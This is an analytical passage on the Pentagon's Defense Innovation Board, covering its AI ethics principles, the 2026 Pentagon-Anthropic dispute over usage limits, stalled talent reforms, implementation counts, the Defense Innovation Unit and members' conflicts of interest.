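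The department has meanwhile worked to enforce a different set of principles. In October 2026 its contracting chief issued templates for writing the White House's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" requirements into purchases of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance is mandatory and that suppliers must provide documents to prove it.

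### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" order soon led to a public fight with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* traces it to the January memo, which conflicted with the company's existing terms. In contract talks that February, Anthropic insisted that the department not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. According to Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set rules for its use of AI.

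Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, defended the department's position by arguing that if troops got used to a company's model, its restrictions could stop them from using it in an emergency. He also told DefenseScoop that the department already had policies on what staff could do with AI, as it did for any other use of computers.

On 27 February Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk and barred defense contractors from working with it (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and in October it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case.

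The ethics principles do not seem to have played a direct part in the dispute, although it concerned the kind of question they were written to address. They could not have settled it, because none of the five bans autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department can change its own policies whenever it likes. An internal policy therefore gave Anthropic no guarantee, whether or not the secretary of defense believed in it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that the company would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had written limits into law.

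### Whether the principles restrained anything

A skeptic could reasonably say the principles were for show. The strongest evidence is that the department adopted a principle of reliability without the methods to show that a system met it. A few months earlier, in 2019, Tarraf and colleagues had found that methods for testing AI were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", particularly in systems where a failure could endanger people. They recommended that every funded AI project include a budget for testing. A rule like that, with a standard that systems had to pass, would probably have restrained program managers more than a list of values did.

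Defense One took the opposite view of the principles' worth. It argued that under the new contract language, a use of AI need only meet the legal standard that applies to force in general. The strategy also did not withdraw the department's older preference for human control over autonomous weapons, so commanders could interpret that preference differently or ignore it. Defense One thought the principles were meant to fill this sort of gap. They do require more than legality. A commander might lawfully use a system that nobody had tested for the task or could reliably switch off, but that system would fail the reliable and governable principles.

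How much the military loses by neglecting the principles depends partly on whether other rules require the same things, and some now do. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires testing and evaluation of AI systems across the national security agencies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum adds that systems in use should be "robust, steerable, controllable" and that lines of accountability should stay clear. This covers much of what the board meant by reliable, governable and responsible. The principles on unintended bias and traceability have less obvious replacements, and the Air Force was already struggling with traceability.

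## Advice on talent and culture, and the dispute over Silicon Valley advisers

The first three recommendations on the board's 2016 list were to appoint a chief innovation officer, create a career track for computer scientists, and reward experimentation. These proposals on people and culture have fared worse than the software pathway or the AI ethics principles.

### The chief innovation officer

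Carter announced the post in October 2016, the month he received the proposal. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carter to Create Chief Innovation Position* reported that the officer would be a senior adviser to the secretary and lead innovation work, including some of the board's ideas. Carter did not say who would get the job, according to the Washington Examiner's *Carter creates new chief innovation officer at the Pentagon*.

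The Defense Innovation Board wanted the officer to connect an "innovation archipelago" of offices that did good work but rarely talked to each other. The text it approved the following January described two ways to create the post. An officer reporting directly to the secretary or deputy secretary would have authority and a budget, but would need Senate confirmation, which could delay or stop the reform. An adviser on a fixed term could start immediately but might lack the influence to change much. The board preferred something close to the first option in the long run, but Carter had announced something closer to the second.

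RAND's *The Pentagon's New Chief Innovation Officer Should Tread Lightly* (2016) urged caution on whoever got the job, but nobody seems to have held it. Carter left in January 2017. Congress had meanwhile ordered the department to split its acquisition office in two and give one half to a new under secretary for research and engineering, who would act as chief technology officer. Marcuse, the board's executive director, said that the question of an innovation officer was now tied to that change, and that other offices were already doing much of what the board had wanted. Asked about the post, Schmidt said the board did not want to "get in the middle of how the Pentagon runs itself" (FedScoop's *What will happen to the plans for a chief innovation officer*), which was an odd reply because the board's recommendation concerned how the Pentagon was run.

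Congress would have had to approve the stronger version of the post, but Carter or Mattis could have appointed an adviser on his own authority. The department was therefore largely responsible for the failure.

The nearest equivalent today to the officer the board proposed is the chief technology officer, who leads six of the department's innovation offices under a January 2026 reorganization. This provides some of the coordination the board asked for, but the board had considered the two jobs distinct and wanted its officer to concentrate on training, talent and culture.

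### Careers and rewards

The board wanted the military to have a separate career track for computer scientists, as it does for doctors and lawyers. It complained that some personnel trained for about two years and then worked in the field for only two or three. Carter promised to do the easier part of the proposal, recruiting more computer scientists and software engineers.

The board later voted for a broader career field covering innovation, science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Marne Levine argued that the field would help the department keep people with scarce skills, ExecutiveGov reported. But in April 2018 Schmidt told Congress that most of the airmen learning to write software at Kessel Run were on temporary assignments, because the project had no permanent posts for them.

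Congress then provided for an officer to recruit and manage digital engineers in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020. At a March 2020 meeting, the Defense Innovation Board endorsed the idea and suggested the shorter title of Digital People Officer. Jennifer Pahlka, a member who helped lead the board's workforce studies, warned that Congress could not simply order the system to fill the talent gap. She said the hiring rules were so entangled that advice on them easily led to only small changes.

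Schmidt supported the proposal but was blunter, saying the board was still "whittling around the edges of the bureaucracy", with hundreds of talented people in an organization of three million. He suggested a sixth service academy, for cyber, or a virtual equivalent. A staff update at the same meeting listed progress on AI, cloud computing, data, software, network security and 5G. It mentioned none of the three recommendations on people and culture, though there may simply have been no news that quarter.

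Four years later, the board was still asking for a career path for innovators. In July 2024, Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, presented a study that found innovators often could not get promoted and left in frustration. He wanted a path for them within existing careers and suggested considering a separate one (Defense Innovation Board's *Summer Board Meeting Agenda* (2024)). The following January, Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, said the department had appointed its first chief talent management officer but remained "woefully behind the private sector" in managing talent. Creating such a path, like creating the software developers' track, would have required the services and the department's personnel officials to rewrite their own rules.

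The third proposal was to reward experimentation with bonuses and awards for managers who encouraged new ideas, because the board thought a "zero defect mentality" discouraged staff from taking sensible risks. The board also recommended prizes for people who simplified procedures. Carter announced innovation contests. Something like the prizes has existed at the Air Force Research Laboratory, whose chief information officer, Alexis Bonnell, told the July 2024 meeting that she paid staff a "kill bonus" for finding work the laboratory could stop doing. She did not credit the board with the idea.

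At the same meeting, Mullen said that the department too often rewarded the status quo. Both accounts can be true, because a manager like Bonnell can pay a bonus from her own budget but cannot decide whom the Air Force promotes.

### How many recommendations the department carried out

Under Bloomberg, the board produced eight studies with more than 150 recommendations. Two appeared in July 2023, one on the department's science and technology strategy and one on the "valley of death", the gap between a working prototype and a production contract. Two more followed in January 2024, one on barriers to innovation and one on data. The last four, from the summer of 2024 and January 2025, covered allies, incentives, companies new to defense, and unmanned weapons.

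On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, *Advancing National Security Efforts* (Lopez, 2025), an article for the Pentagon's news service, reported that the department had implemented "nearly half" of the 73 recommendations in the first four studies and "adopted for implementation" a third of the 65 in the next two. The article does not say who did the counting, what qualified as implementation or which recommendations met that standard, and it does not point to any item-by-item list.

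Bloomberg gave a different figure at the board's meeting two days earlier, saying that the department had implemented 40 percent of "our initial recommendations" by the end of 2024 (Defense Innovation Board (2025)). He had forecast the same percentage in July 2024.

Bloomberg may have been counting all six studies, which would roughly reconcile the two figures. Half of 73 recommendations and a third of 65 add up to about 58 of 138, or 42 percent. In that case, he counted advice that the department had only agreed to carry out as "implemented". If he meant just the first four studies, 40 percent would be 29 of the 73 recommendations, rather less than "nearly half".

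Even a careful count of implemented recommendations would not show how many changes were due to the board, because the department may already have been making some of them. In November 2022, eight months before the board's first new studies, Hicks started her own effort to remove barriers to innovation. It identified nearly 50 problems facing companies, universities and other innovators, according to the Department of Defense's *Structuring Change to Last* (2024).

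The board's own assessment that week was much gloomier. In *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation* (2025), the board quoted its 2023 conclusion that the department had found good ways to bring in new technology but had never turned them into a repeatable process, and said that this was still true. Companies new to defense still did not know where to start, and the department still could not test, buy and field new technology within weeks or months.

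The count and the assessment can both be right, since the department could have carried out dozens of small recommendations without removing the main obstacles. Some of the changes may also have been too recent to show results. But the count is a poor measure of outcomes. Hicks came closer to measuring them when she said that at least $375 billion had gone to nontraditional defense companies over four years, though she gave no earlier total for comparison.

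### Enlarging the Defense Innovation Unit

The board had wanted more money for the Defense Innovation Unit since its first list, which named the unit among several small offices that deserved more investment. In January 2025 it proposed making the unit a "Sherpa" that would guide new companies from their first contact with the department to a production contract. The unit would need more staff and a bigger budget to do this.

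By then the unit was already growing. Lloyd Austin had made it report directly to him in 2023, and Congress had raised its budget to $983 million for fiscal 2024, as Albon noted. The board's 2025 advice cannot have caused either change.

A lack of measurable targets also weakened the argument for more money. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), published that February, found that the unit had made 450 prototype awards from fiscal 2016 through 2023. The unit reported that 51 percent of its completed prototypes had gone into production. But it had no measurable targets for the larger goal it had since taken on, which was to meet the military's most critical needs. GAO made six recommendations. In May 2025 the unit said a working group would set targets in time for its fiscal 2026 assessment, and GAO's notes from that period list all six recommendations as open. The board had asked that an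 expanded unit assess the department's other innovation offices with "tangible key performance indicators", though the unit did not yet have a full set for itself.

In January 2026 the department made the unit a field activity, which it said would give the unit clear missions and lasting authority. The Defense Innovation Unit (2026) announced that it would remain the department's main point of contact for commercial companies, which is close to what the board had asked for. But it would belong to a group led by the chief technology officer, so it seems to have lost some of the independence that Austin gave it. In the announcement, the unit credited a memo by Hegseth and did not mention the board or a larger budget.

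### What supporters credit

The founders expected outsiders to see the department's problems for themselves and persuade the secretary to fix them. The fullest defense of the idea that outsiders could see the problems is Schmidt's 2018 testimony. He said that he and his colleagues had visited dozens of installations and met hundreds of service members, many of whom had good ideas that rules and procedures prevented them from using. He concluded, "DoD does not have an innovation problem; it has an innovation adoption problem."

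The best evidence that the visits produced results comes from an operations center in Qatar, where officers took eight hours to plan tanker flights on a whiteboard, according to The New York Times' *‘I Could Solve Most of Your Problems’* (2020). After Schmidt's visit, he and department officials worked with the software company Pivotal to give the officers a better tool. Schmidt told Congress that the work there had saved hundreds of millions of dollars in fuel and maintenance. That would be a real outcome, though the figure is his own. The project also depended on the Defense Innovation Unit, which supported it and, unlike the board, could buy things.

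Supporters also valued the board's access to the secretary. A spokeswoman for Mattis said he had insisted that members see the whole department and had "fully leveraged their unique experience". Access helped get advice adopted, as with the ethics principles, but it was not enough to secure an innovation officer. Carter accepted that proposal within weeks, yet there was still no officer when he left.

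Schmidt's testimony helps explain why. He found decision-making "surprisingly diffuse" for a hierarchical organization, and even the most senior leaders told him they did not feel fully in charge of anything. If he is right, persuading the secretary was only a small part of getting the board's advice adopted.

By March 2020 Schmidt explained the board's successes somewhat differently. He told the public meeting that the department worked by building consensus among staffs, and he gave much of the credit to Marcuse, who had won support inside the bureaucracy and in Congress while Schmidt complained about the bureaucracy in public. He said the JAIC had resulted from a great deal of this work. Marcuse, who was leaving for a job at Google, described his aim as "building the bridge between Washington and Silicon Valley" (GovConWire's *Former DIB Exec Director Joshua Marcuse to Join Google’s Public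 Sector Business* (2020)).

This explanation fits the evidence better than the original one. It also suggests that the board depended heavily on a patient insider, and a panel of famous outsiders could easily have lacked one.

### What skeptics say advice cannot change

In May 2020, The New York Times judged that the Pentagon had adopted few of the recommendations Schmidt helped to produce. That is fair on the personnel advice but too harsh overall, since the department had accepted the ethics principles that February. Mac Thornberry, a Republican congressman who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee, expected Schmidt to be frustrated. Unlike in the private sector, he said, "you can't just snap your fingers and make it happen".

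Thornberry later joined the board and remained doubtful. When the board reviewed the department's science and technology strategy in 2023, he said "We have our doubts" and pointed to the department's culture, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends Culture, Strategic Capital Improvements*. In January 2025 he told the board that its studies kept finding problems with people, processes and organizational behavior rather than technology, but he thought the department could solve them.

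The board made the skeptics' case most sharply in a footnote to its January 2025 report. It counted 27 major investigations of defense acquisition between 1960 and 2009, followed by two congressional panels and several think-tank reviews. It said nearly all of them had blamed a shortage of ideas less than the failure of leaders in Congress and the department to change bad incentives. Advisory boards mainly supply ideas, and by this board's own account the Pentagon already had plenty of them.

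Congress is part of the problem. It controls funding, and in her farewell speech to the board, Hicks asked Congress to support new ways of doing business and to stop relying on stopgap budgets. Schmidt testified that people at all levels had told him they followed procedure so rigidly partly because they feared criticism from Congress.

The career track supports the skeptics, because the board asked for it repeatedly over eight years but its members could not change what promotion boards reward. The unit's budget is more mixed evidence. Substantial growth required an appropriation, but Congress will sometimes pay for the kind of reform the board favored.

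The board praised AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm, for funds that combine public and private money to help companies move from prototype to production. In 2024 those funds provided about $1.9 billion to 158 companies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Success With CCA Points Way to Greater Innovation, Board Says*. The board wanted every service to have something similar, but found that the Air Force had not given AFWERX enough people to expand its approach.

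None of this refutes the view that the military needs commercial technology. *A Requiem for Defense Innovation?* (2023), a chapter in a book on defense budgeting, treats the war in Ukraine as demonstrating the hypothesis behind Carter's innovation initiatives. Carter could have been right about the need for this technology and still have relied too much on advisers to bring it in.

### Members' business interests

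Other critics worried that the board might have too much influence. The main investigation, *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019), centers on Roma Laster, the Pentagon employee responsible for making sure members followed ethics rules.

In August 2017 Laster objected to a plan for Mattis to swear in Jeff Bezos at Amazon's headquarters, because Bezos had not completed the background check for a security clearance. The department canceled the ceremony hours beforehand, and Bezos never took the seat Carter had offered him. Amazon said the department had told it that Bezos did not need a clearance.

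Laster also questioned Schmidt's access. Mattis had let board members travel anywhere and talk to anyone about all but the most secret programs, while three members worked directly or indirectly for Google. At one briefing, Schmidt asked which company provided the cloud computing for a data project. Told it was Amazon, he asked whether the staff had considered other providers. Laster recorded this as a "point of concern", since Google also sold cloud services.

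Laster later filed a grievance saying her boss had told her that Schmidt was a billionaire who "would never accept pushback, warnings or limits". The department took her off the board's staff in November 2017 and denied the grievance. A former official said she had lost the job for insisting on the rules, while a Silicon Valley supporter thought the bureaucracy was using rules to slow down change.

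The department replied that Schmidt's privileges were "no more and no less" than under Carter. Schmidt told The New York Times that he had followed the rules on conflicts, and Marcuse called him "scrupulous and diligent", although Marcuse worked for Google by then.

Project Maven raised a similar question. Schmidt watched drone operators at work in Nevada in 2016, and a little over a year later Google won a $17 million subcontract to help automate part of their work. Schmidt said he had encouraged the Pentagon to pursue Maven but had no part in choosing Google. The reporting does not show that he was involved in that choice.

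In a December 2022 letter to Austin, Democratic Senator Warren (2022) extended the criticism to Schmidt's private investments. His venture capital firm had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force had selected for contracts worth up to $950 million. Warren asked whether Schmidt had received any ethics waivers and whether the department had known about the firm's investments. Much of her letter concerns a separate AI commission that Schmidt also chaired. Schmidt had already denied urging the department to buy from Rebellion.

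The cloud advice is the best test of these concerns. In 2016 the board recommended a rapid move to commercial standards, including cloud computing, and Mattis chose that course the following summer. The final impetus seems to have come from outside the board, after Mattis visited Amazon and met the investor Marc Andreessen. Google later withdrew from the competition for the department's $10 billion cloud contract without submitting a bid. The advice therefore did not win that contract for Google, Schmidt's company, but it did favor a market in which Google competed. Pentagon officials were right to worry about an adviser in that position, whether or not he ever misused it.

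The criticism is much weaker for the personnel advice. A military career track for programmers would have had no obvious benefit for Google, and might have made it harder for technology companies to hire those programmers. Yet the department was more willing to act on the cloud advice. By March 2020, the board's staff reported that the Air Force intended to invest $9 billion in digital and cloud systems. Company influence might explain some of that difference, but a simpler explanation is that the Pentagon can buy computing without changing whom it promotes.

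The later board applied conflict rules in public. When it voted on its study of unmanned weapons in January 2025, Will Roper, a former Air Force acquisition chief, announced his recusal. Bloomberg, who had chaired the board for more than two years, said he had not known recusal was an option.
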